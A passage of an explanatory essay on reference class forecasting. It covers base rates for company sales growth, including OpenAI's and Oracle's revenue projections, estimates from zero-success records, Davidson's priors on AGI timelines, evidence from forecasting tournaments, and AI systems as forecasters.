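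*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) extended the test to classes that match companies on several measures at once. The table shows the average error of the best version of each approach at nine points of the distribution of one-year growth.

| How the class was chosen | Average miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|
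| Similar on several financial measures | 0.05 |
| Similar change in profit margin over six years | 0.17 |
| All companies from recent years | 0.50 |
| Similar sales | 0.57 |
| Same industry | 0.73 |

Financial analysts commonly compare a company with others in its industry, but here the industry classes did worse than no selection. In the earlier study, they also came last for growth over three and five years, though not over ten. A resemblance that seems obvious can therefore be a poor basis for a reference class, and analysts would have had little reason to suspect this without a test.

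But all the misses are small, and the test measures only whether the stated probabilities are right on average. A forecaster could do well on it by giving every company the same wide range, even if they couldn't tell a fast-growing company from a failing one. Theising considered scoring rules, which reward both accurate probabilities and the ability to tell companies apart, but judged them infeasible with these data.

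He also tried 67,420 combinations of variables and methods for each time horizon, and with so many, the best one may have come out ahead partly by luck. The usual safeguard is to choose the method on one set of cases and test it on another. *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, which forecasts a company's earnings from past companies with similar histories, chose its main settings using only data from 1979 to 1995. Missing failures are a problem here too. Only 48 per cent of the companies remained in the data for ten years, and the ten-year growth rates leave out the rest.

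### Choosing a class by a statistical formula

In 2009 the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed treating the choice of a reference class as a choice between statistical models. Courts face the same problem when each side in a case presents figures from a different class. The main tool he discussed is Akaike's information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2*k* − 2 ln *L*

Here *k* is the number of rates the forecaster estimates, and *L* is the probability of the recorded outcomes if those rates are correct. A lower score is better. Splitting a class in two always fits the recorded outcomes at least as well, but the 2*k* term adds a penalty for the extra rate.

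Suppose there are 40 past technologies, 20 military and 20 civilian, and governments built half of the 40. Treating them as one class gives a score of 57.5. If governments built 13 of the military technologies and 7 of the civilian ones, treating them as two classes gives 55.8, which is lower, so the forecaster should separate them and use 65 per cent for a new military technology. But if the counts were 12 and 8, two classes would score 57.8, and the forecaster should keep them together and use 50 per cent. The advantage of the formula is that two people with the same data and candidate classes will make the same choice. With only 40 cases, though, that choice can depend on how somebody coded two of them.

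*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A bank can use thousands of loans to check which classes predict repayment. People forecasting AIR-10 have 35 innovations from different periods and industries, far too few to seriously test their choice of class on held-out cases.

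Even when the records are this sparse, people who disagree can agree on a procedure. Each side nominates classes, and they settle the weights before anyone counts the outcomes. Anyone who dislikes the result then has to point to an error in the count, or to evidence about the new case that the classes left out, instead of simply proposing another class.

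## Forecasting something that has never happened

Even when people agree on a reference class, the outcome they care about may never have occurred in it. The base rate is then zero, which is a bad forecast because, under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be given that record. The answer depends mainly on how many independent cases the record contains.

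### The rule of three and Laplace's estimate

If the true success rate is *p* and a class has *N* independent cases, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*N*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*N* as an approximate 95 per cent upper limit on the true rate, a method called the rule of three. If none of 30 past programmes met its deadline, the limit is 3/30, or 10 per cent. That record is compatible with a true rate of 5 per cent but hard to reconcile with one of 20 per cent.

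The rule of three gives an upper limit, but forecasters often need a single estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived one by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely before any cases are observed. After *N* cases without a success, his estimate of the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(*N* + 2). For the 30 programmes this is 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

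Both formulas assume that the cases are independent. If the 30 records describe only ten programmes, each entered three times, the upper limit rises to 30 per cent (26 per cent by the exact formula, since the rule of three is less accurate for small classes), and Laplace's estimate rises to 1/12, or 8 per cent.

### OpenAI's growth forecast

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029. It had taken in $3.7 billion in 2024, so the projection meant growth of 108 per cent a year for five years. In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) looked for precedents among US public companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Between 1950 and 2024, these companies grew by an average of 7.0 per cent a year over five-year periods, and none matched the growth rate OpenAI projected.

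The sample contains 18,897 five-year periods from only 2,229 companies, or about eight and a half per company. A company might appear for both 2010 to 2015 and 2011 to 2016, which share four of their five years of growth. The limits therefore depend on whether each period or each company counts as one case.

| What counts as one case | *N* | Upper limit (3/*N*) | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
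| Each five-year period | 18,897 | 0.016% | 0.005% |
| Each fifth period, to remove most of the overlap | about 3,780 | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Each company | 2,229 | 0.13% | 0.04% |

Mauboussin and Callahan write that both methods give less than 0.1 per cent. That is true if each period counts as one observation, but if each company does, the upper limit is above 0.1 per cent. The last row also measures the share of companies that grow this fast in any of their periods, which is slightly different from OpenAI's forecast for one particular period.

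Companies aren't fully independent either, because a single invention can lift a whole industry. If growth of 108 per cent a year requires a new kind of technology, the relevant cases may be technologies rather than companies. Suppose there had been 20 comparable technologies since 1950 and none had produced a company that grew this fast. The upper limit on the chance that the next one would do so would then be about 15 per cent. OpenAI's chance would be lower, since a rival might benefit instead.

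So the zero is strong evidence that this kind of growth is rare among companies, but much weaker evidence about what a new technology can do. The sample also leaves out companies that disappeared before completing their five years, including any that a larger company bought while they were growing fast.

### Standard deviations and fat tails

Mauboussin and Callahan also express the forecast in standard deviations, a measure of how widely growth rates vary around their average. The standard deviation in their sample is 10.6 percentage points, so 108 per cent is (108 − 7.0)/10.6, or about 9.5 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve, a result at least that high has a probability of about 1 in 10²¹. If growth rates did follow that distribution, and a trillion companies each tried a million times, the chance that any of them would succeed would be only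 about one in a thousand.

Growth rates do not follow a normal distribution, as the two researchers acknowledge in a note. The real distribution has fatter tails, so extreme results are more common. The researchers report that about one company in 1,000 grew by 55 to 60 per cent a year. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation would put only about 3 in a million in that range, several hundred times too few. The range is 4.5 to 5 standard deviations above the average, and the error gets much larger further out.

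The forecast's probability depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of companies grow faster than 55 per cent a year, and that the share halves with every extra 10 percentage points. About 1 in 39,000 would then grow faster than 108 per cent. This tail is invented, but it fits the record, because a sample of 18,897 periods would more likely than not contain no such case. The figure of 9.5 standard deviations means that the forecast is far outside ordinary experience, but it is not a usable probability.

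### Where to draw the boundary

OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion for 2025 and had also forecast $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7 per cent a year. Mauboussin and Callahan repeated the count for this newer forecast. They found no growth that fast in almost 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, or in more than 16,400 that began with at least $6.5 billion.

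The cut-off of $6.5 billion is oddly precise. Whoever chose it may have lowered it until just before it would have included a company that had grown fast enough. If so, the rule of three would give too low an upper limit on the success rate for the wider class, because the rule is valid only if the cut-off was chosen before anyone looked at the outcomes. A success just below the cut-off would be the most informative case in the data and worth naming.

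They made a similar comparison for Oracle, which forecast that its cloud revenue would rise from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years, or 75 per cent a year. No company with sales of $5.6 billion or more had grown that fast over five years. The reference class fits less well here, because Oracle's cloud business is a division that can draw on the money and customers of a much larger company.

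### A search without a sampling frame

In October 2025 Epoch AI examined another OpenAI projection, $100 billion of revenue in 2028, and found no company that had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. The fastest US companies, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight. Outside the US, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took five.

We can't use the rule of three to set an upper limit from this zero, because nobody knows *N*. The writer had no comprehensive database of company revenue, relied largely on queries to AI models with some manual checks, and asked readers to send in faster examples. A search like this is good at finding famous cases but may miss obscure ones, though a company that reached $100 billion so quickly would be hard to overlook.

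The near misses from the search were more useful. Nvidia started from about $28 billion in revenue and more than doubled it in each of two years, which accounted for almost all of its progress towards $100 billion. Epoch AI called this the most optimistic reference point for OpenAI. Gilead Sciences and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy also more than doubled their revenue in a year from above $10 billion, but their revenue then levelled off and declined over the next two years.

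In May, Mauboussin and Callahan returned to the subject in Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (2026), which describes base rates as "dynamic distributions" and accepts that past results don't make OpenAI's projected growth unachievable. In OpenAI's favour, it lists the product's rapid adoption, the company's high growth over one year, and the record of businesses built on software and other intangible assets. On the other side, there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, but no company in the record has matched the projected growth. Most of the all-time leaders in sales growth got there by buying other companies, which makes the comparison harder for OpenAI.

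### What happened in 2026

Most news about AI companies' income gives a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be far higher than its actual revenue for the year. In the November version of its prospectus, Anthropic reported a run rate of about $81 billion at 31 October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic calculates this figure by multiplying its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (AP, 2026). Even if revenue stayed at the October rate for the whole last quarter, the total for the year would be only about $53 billion.

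*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic together, so that customers moving from one to the other don't look like growth. The total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. The combined figure is a good measure of demand for leading AI models, but it can't be compared directly with growth records for single companies.

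The total is also somewhat too high. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's share, just over $40 billion, included money from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. In late September a report put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion, while the company gave investors a figure close to $50 billion. By one account, the higher number came from investors who were trying to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's. Fortune (2026) had warned in August that the two companies might calculate their run rates differently.

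Growth then slowed at both companies. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, to $17 billion. The company warns in its prospectus that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its internal expectations.

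OpenAI had fallen behind newer, higher expectations but was probably still ahead of its 2025 forecast, so the shortfall is weaker evidence for the base rate than it sounds. The 2025 forecast put 2026 revenue at 2.3 times that of 2025, or about $30 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts growth in that quarter at nearly 50 per cent, which implies a little under $7 billion in the second quarter. At a run rate of $50 billion, the fourth quarter would bring in $12.5 billion. If the first quarter brought in about $5 billion, which fits the run rate of roughly $21 billion at the start of the year, the total for 2026 would be about $34 billion.

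None of the long-range forecasts has reached its target date. The table uses the rough estimate of $34 billion to show how much more OpenAI would need to grow.

| Forecast | Growth still needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI run rate of $70 billion | 40% in one month | End of 2026 |
| OpenAI revenue of $100 billion | About 70% a year for two years | 2028 |
| OpenAI revenue of $145 billion | About 60% a year for three years | 2029 |
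| OpenAI revenue of $200 billion | About 55% a year for four years | 2030 |
| Oracle cloud revenue of $166 billion | 75% a year from the 2025 level | Fiscal year 2030 |

The run-rate target looks very unlikely to be met. The outlook for 2028 has improved because Nvidia grew by more than 70 per cent a year for two years from a similar starting level, so OpenAI would no longer be attempting something that no company has done.

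### "Some company" and "this company"

A person who doubts that OpenAI will meet its forecast can still expect some company to grow that fast. Laplace's method shows how far apart the two claims can be. After *N* cases with no success, the chance of at least one success in the next *M* cases is

*M*/(*N* + *M* + 1)

If none of 2,229 past companies has done something, the chance that the next one will is 1/2,231, or 0.04 per cent. The chance that at least one of the next 2,229 will is 2,229/4,459, or just under 50 per cent. The same data therefore support both long odds against any company named in advance and roughly even odds that one of the next 2,229 will succeed.

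But a company that has already grown exceptionally fast is no longer a random member of the class, so 0.04 per cent is too low for OpenAI unless there is other evidence against the company. Anthropic is another candidate, since it could also reach $100 billion by 2028. Its run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue for that year must have been lower. An investor who correctly predicted in 2025 that an AI company would break the record might still have invested in the wrong one.

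### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster can look up thousands of companies' sales, but there is no list of past cases for AGI. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to estimate the chances of AGI being developed from very little information. By AGI he meant computer programs that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The study of government AI projects later reused Davidson's list of ambitious technologies.

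Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that could succeed or fail. Laplace's rule gives absurd results here, because before any trials it puts the chance of success at 1/2. In 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field, it would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI in their first year. Davidson replaced the 1/2 with a first-trial probability, *f*, that the forecaster chooses:

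chance of success in the next trial = 1/(1/*f* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of trials that have failed so far. If *f* is 1/2, the formula matches Laplace's. If *f* is 1/300, the forecaster is in effect starting with a record of 300 imaginary trials, one of them a success, and then adding the real failures.

To choose *f*, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including his list of ambitious technologies, notable mathematical conjectures, and technologies that transformed work and society as the Industrial Revolution did. For conjectures, he used an AI Impacts study which had found that about half were resolved within 117 years, which implies a chance of about 1/170 a year. He used the classes as rough guides rather than averaging them, and settled on about 1/300 for the first year of research, with 1/100 and 1/1,000 as plausible alternatives.

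If the years 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failed trials, the chance of success in 2021 was 1/(300 + 64), or 0.27 per cent. The chance of at least one success in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or 4.2 per cent. Other choices of *f* give quite different answers.

| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 9% |
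| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 1.5% |

Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so these definitions produced more trials before 2036 and gave higher probabilities. Weighing the versions together, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8 per cent, with a range of roughly 1 to 18 per cent.

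As the table shows, the method's main weakness is that its answer comes almost entirely from the forecaster's choice of *f*. With *f* at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. The start date matters much less. Moving it back to 1943 would add 13 failures and change the 4.2 per cent to 4.1. The reference class problem therefore remains, since someone who prefers another class will choose another *f*.

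A critic can also object to treating the years as similar trials. If AGI requires several discoveries in sequence, the chance of success was close to zero in 1957 and rises with each discovery, so the early failures are weak evidence about later years. Counting trials in units of research effort or computing power accounts for changes in the amount of work, but not for whether the work has reached its last stage.

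The conjecture class has a selection problem too. Conjectures that somebody proves within a month rarely become notable, unlike those that stay open for a century. A list of notable conjectures therefore probably makes problems look harder than they were when first posed, which would bias *f* downwards.

Davidson deliberately ignored how capable AI systems were and how fast they were improving, because he wanted a starting point to which forecasters could add that evidence. His 8 per cent was therefore not a complete forecast, even in 2021. Forecasters now also have more than five more years of results to consider, including some that bear directly on one of his reference classes.

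### When the base rate itself changes

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). The next month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct a day after its release.

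Two famous proofs don't establish a new rate, because people notice problems that get solved. A better test uses a list drawn up beforehand. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and six were still open at the start of 2026. At the old rate of 1 in 170 a year, the chance that mathematicians would resolve at least one of the six during 2026 was about 3.5 per cent. If the rate had risen to 10 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 47 per cent. Resolving at least one therefore favours the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of roughly 13. That ratio is too high, because the Riemann proof is what brings the list to mind. But a forecaster would also have good reason to expect a change, since the old rate described people working without capable AI, and mathematicians now have a new way to find proofs.

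The rate of 1 in 170 is still a fair summary of the period it came from, but it would be a mistake to apply it to 2027 as though nothing had changed. It would also be a mistake to assume that the pace of late 2026 will continue. AI systems may solve the problems that suit them first and then slow down, or newer systems may increase the pace again.

The proofs weaken the assumption that the chance of success stays the same from one calendar year to the next, except for what people learn from failures. They don't show that Davidson should have chosen a higher first-trial probability, because that number describes the first year of AI research, when no AI system could help with a hard proof. The proofs also result from AI progress, so a forecaster who raises the chance of AGI because AI is proving theorems should not raise it again because the conjecture class now has a higher base rate.

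A forecaster can check for a shifting rate by dividing the record by date. Epoch AI found seven US companies that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion within about a decade, and six of them reached $100 billion in the last fifteen years. This is partly because economic growth makes a fixed dollar threshold easier to reach, so the forecaster should repeat the count with a threshold set as a share of GDP.

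A forecaster could publish a list of 100 open conjectures on 1 January 2027 and count those that people or AI systems resolve by the end of the year. If the count were zero, the rule of three would put the annual rate below about 3 per cent, a limit well above the old rate of 0.6 per cent. But if the same few AI systems attempt all 100, they may fail on many for the same reason, and the true limit would be higher.

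## Adjusting the base rate to the case at hand

A base rate describes a typical member of a class, and every new case differs from the typical one. To turn a base rate into a forecast, the forecaster lists the features that set the case apart, including unfavourable ones, and compares how common each was among past successes and past failures.

Suppose that 10 of 100 past programmes succeeded, so the base rate is 10 per cent, and that the new programme already has a working prototype. At the same stage, 6 of the 10 successes had a prototype, and so did 18 of the 90 failures. Prototypes were therefore three times as common among successes (60 per cent) as among failures (20 per cent), which is a likelihood ratio of 3. A 10 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 9, so the calculation is

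new odds = 1/9 × 3 = 1/3

Odds of 1 to 3 are a 25 per cent chance. Counting directly gives the same answer, because 6 of the 24 programmes with a prototype succeeded. When the records are complete, adjusting for a feature is the same as moving to a narrower class, and it has the same weakness of relying on few cases. With only 10 successes, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5.8, which would put the forecast between 15 and 39 per cent.

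The absence of a feature is also evidence. Four of the 10 successes had no prototype, compared with 72 of the 90 failures. The likelihood ratio for a programme without one is therefore 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, which lowers its chance of success from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent.

If nobody recorded the feature, the forecaster has to guess how common it was among the successes and among the failures. A forecaster who guesses that 90 per cent of the successes and 80 per cent of the failures had a brilliant director gets a ratio of 1.125, which raises a 10 per cent chance of success to only about 11 per cent.

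### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the new programme also has private investors, who were likewise three times as common among successes as among failures. Multiplying the odds by 3 again would give a 50 per cent chance. But investors tend to favour programmes with a prototype. If they had backed every programme that had one and no others, their support would add no information, and the chance would still be 25 per cent.

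The overlap is usually only partial. The second ratio should then compare only the successes and failures that had a prototype. If investors backed 5 of those 6 successes and 12 of the 18 failures, the ratio is (5/6)/(12/18), or 1.25, and the chance of success rises from 25 to 29 per cent.

Several small likelihood ratios can distort an estimate as much as one large one. Eight independent features with a ratio of 1.5 each would raise a 10 per cent chance to 74 per cent, but an enthusiast can easily list eight good things about a project that all result from its having plenty of money. Treating them as independent counts the funding eight times. A forecaster can also count it twice by choosing a class of well-funded programmes because the new one is well funded, then raising the estimate for its funding.

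### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known evidence for starting from a base rate comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the design. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of questions, such as whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better.

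The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited thousands of volunteers online. It scored 60 per cent better than the control group in the first year and 78 per cent better in the second. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 per cent of its volunteers "superforecasters" and put them together in teams. About 70 per cent of them kept that status the following year, so their success was not mostly luck.

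The project also randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of no more than an hour. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters did between 6 and 12 per cent better than the untrained ones. This is good evidence that training works, but it does not show that base rates were the reason. In the first year there were two courses. One taught people to use comparison classes, another name for reference classes, along with averaging and statistical models. The other taught them to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine the best and worst cases. Both courses improved scores by almost the same amount, 10 and 11 per cent.

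More specific evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick which of ten principles they had used. They submitted about 6,700 explanations and ticked at least one principle for 69 per cent of them. Using comparison classes was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. The researchers compared scores within each question, so easy questions cannot account for the result. But forecasters' skill might, because the best forecasters may have been more likely to think of comparison classes. Ruling this out would require teaching the principles separately to randomly chosen groups.

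Kokotajlo reports that Tetlock advises starting from the outside view and then adjusting it using the details of the case, usually in many small steps and occasionally in a big one. Tetlock also advises considering the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence.

The tournament tested this advice on a limited range of questions. Most concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, and many, such as whether Russia would test a missile by a certain date, had many precedents. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 per cent. The results are therefore little evidence of how well people distinguish a chance of 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, a distinction that matters a great deal for catastrophes.

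Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) discuss events that may have no reference class, such as a cyberattack that leaves the United States defenceless. They suggest Bayesian methods, which let people state a belief and revise it as evidence arrives. The revisions can follow the same rule as before, but the prior is then not based on a record of past cases.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

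A later tournament applied these forecasting skills to much longer-range questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and were rewarded for accurate predictions and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

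According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. In odds, the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. To adopt the experts' median, a typical superforecaster would have needed evidence about eight times as likely if AI causes extinction as if it does not. Longterm Wiki adds that the debate brought the two groups hardly any closer, so the superforecasters evidently did not get such evidence from months of discussion.

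Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. Three are benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

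| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Taken together, the four outcomes were probably closer to 2 to 4 times as probable on the experts' view as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that treats the outcomes as independent, and anyone who underestimated language models in general was likely to miss all four.

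The experts' optimism about technology helped them less on other questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also predicted far more carbon capture from the air than took place, and the experts were again further off. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

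Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

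The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about extinction, although 38 questions are a small sample for ranking forecasters.

### Adjusting for faster progress

If the superforecasters underestimated AI progress, it seems natural to raise their estimate of the risk from AI. How far to raise it depends on how much the speed of progress affects the risk. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per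 cent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

In odds, that is a factor of about 5.4, which would raise the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is only a rough illustration, because the factor comes from a different group and concerns a catastrophe that need not cause extinction. It also assumes that the superforecasters were certain of slow progress. Anyone who had already given some weight to rapid progress should adjust by less. A forecaster who has adjusted for rapid progress should not add more for each new benchmark record, since the records are how people know that progress is rapid.

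AI progress has continued to outpace forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April 2026. Respondents predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median predictions were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

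The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is another example. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts about AI and the Clay Institute's prize problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. The proof came about 14 months after the survey. If the chance had been the same each year, 60 per cent by 2040 would mean only about 7 per cent by the date of the proof. The proof is consistent with the forecast, but few of the experts can have expected it so soon.

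Correcting for this pattern by moving forecasts towards faster progress is better supported for some AI questions than for others. The four outcomes from the 2022 tournament are fair evidence for doing so on similar questions, because the organisers wrote the questions in advance. The Riemann proof is weaker evidence, since people remember that question because of its answer. There is no such record for artificial general intelligence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

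### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and comparing them with people helps show which parts of forecasting depend on human judgement. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Four of the test's nine sources are forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the other five provide data series such as share prices or counts of protests. In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat every AI model.

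The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended the trend in AI scores and estimated that AI would catch up with superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The systems first matched superforecasters on the data series, where a forecaster can look up past values and calculate a base rate.

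Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison because the human scores come from a single round in 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. It also objects that few of the questions were truly novel. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself says that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time.

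A test with current human forecasters is consistent with the institute's result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every AI system.

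The makers of these systems have rediscovered some of Tetlock's advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for AI forecasters, includes instructions to begin with the base rate for the relevant class and only then weigh the evidence. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, reports a survey of the makers of prize-winning systems. Among the top 15, 40 per cent said their system rigorously calculated base rates, compared with 7 per cent of the lower half. The survey covered many other habits, so this difference could be partly due to chance. The review also found that prompts with the word "Bayesian" in their titles did worse than others, which suggests that telling a model to reason this way is no substitute for giving it good data.

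Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI equal to or better than the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but says researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to other kinds. One kind is the conditional question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Strategists often ask conditional questions, which are hard to score because only one of the possible conditions comes true.

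### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Kokotajlo ended his 2019 review by urging people to use the outside view far more than comes naturally. Two years later he wanted them to stop using the term. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, argues that it originally meant reference class forecasting but had come to cover much else, including:

- extending a trend line
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional opinion
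- correcting for a suspected bias by a guessed amount
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

He had also collected uses of "inside view", and one well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both lists.

Kokotajlo thought each of these methods had its place, but he objected that calling them "the outside view" gives them the credibility of reference classes, which forecasting research has tested. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have counted similar cases or may just find the idea weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses of the term involved a reference class.

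He also criticised the common practice of making one forecast from the outside view and another from the inside view, then averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. The average doesn't show what evidence the inside view is based on. Averaging a 10 per cent base rate with a 60 per cent hunch gives 35 per cent, whether the hunch is based on a working prototype or only on the forecaster's mood. To use likelihood ratios, the forecaster has to identify the prototype as evidence and say how often failures had one.

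Some readers defended the broader distinction. One reviewer found it very useful in practice and argued that we keep words like "truth" and "capitalism" even though people misuse them. This reviewer preferred to ask speakers what they meant. Kokotajlo called that approach "very sensible" but stood by his own. Another reviewer thought the items on each list had something in common, since outside-view arguments involve looking for patterns and inside-view arguments involve looking for mechanisms. That reviewer used the terms only to describe an argument, without implying that one kind was better or backed by science.

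The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. "Outside view" can be a useful label for arguments from patterns, but evidence that one such method works is not evidence that the others do. Some evidence supports extrapolating trends, since simple extrapolation beat the experts in an earlier tournament of Tetlock's and did well again on the 2022 questions. There is no comparable record for distrusting strange claims, though someone could start one by listing strange claims that a group of specialists took seriously and counting how many proved true.

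Yudkowsky, who had complained about reference class tennis, feared that banning the term "outside view" would not help, because people would call their arguments "reference class forecasting" instead and keep choosing classes that gave the answer they wanted. He argued that the outside view had succeeded when the new case was drawn from the same population as the earlier ones. For example, a forecaster might extend a line that had been straight for 20 years by another five, allowing for the chance that it would break. That differs from picking five historical events that all ended the same way and declaring that a sixth belongs with them.

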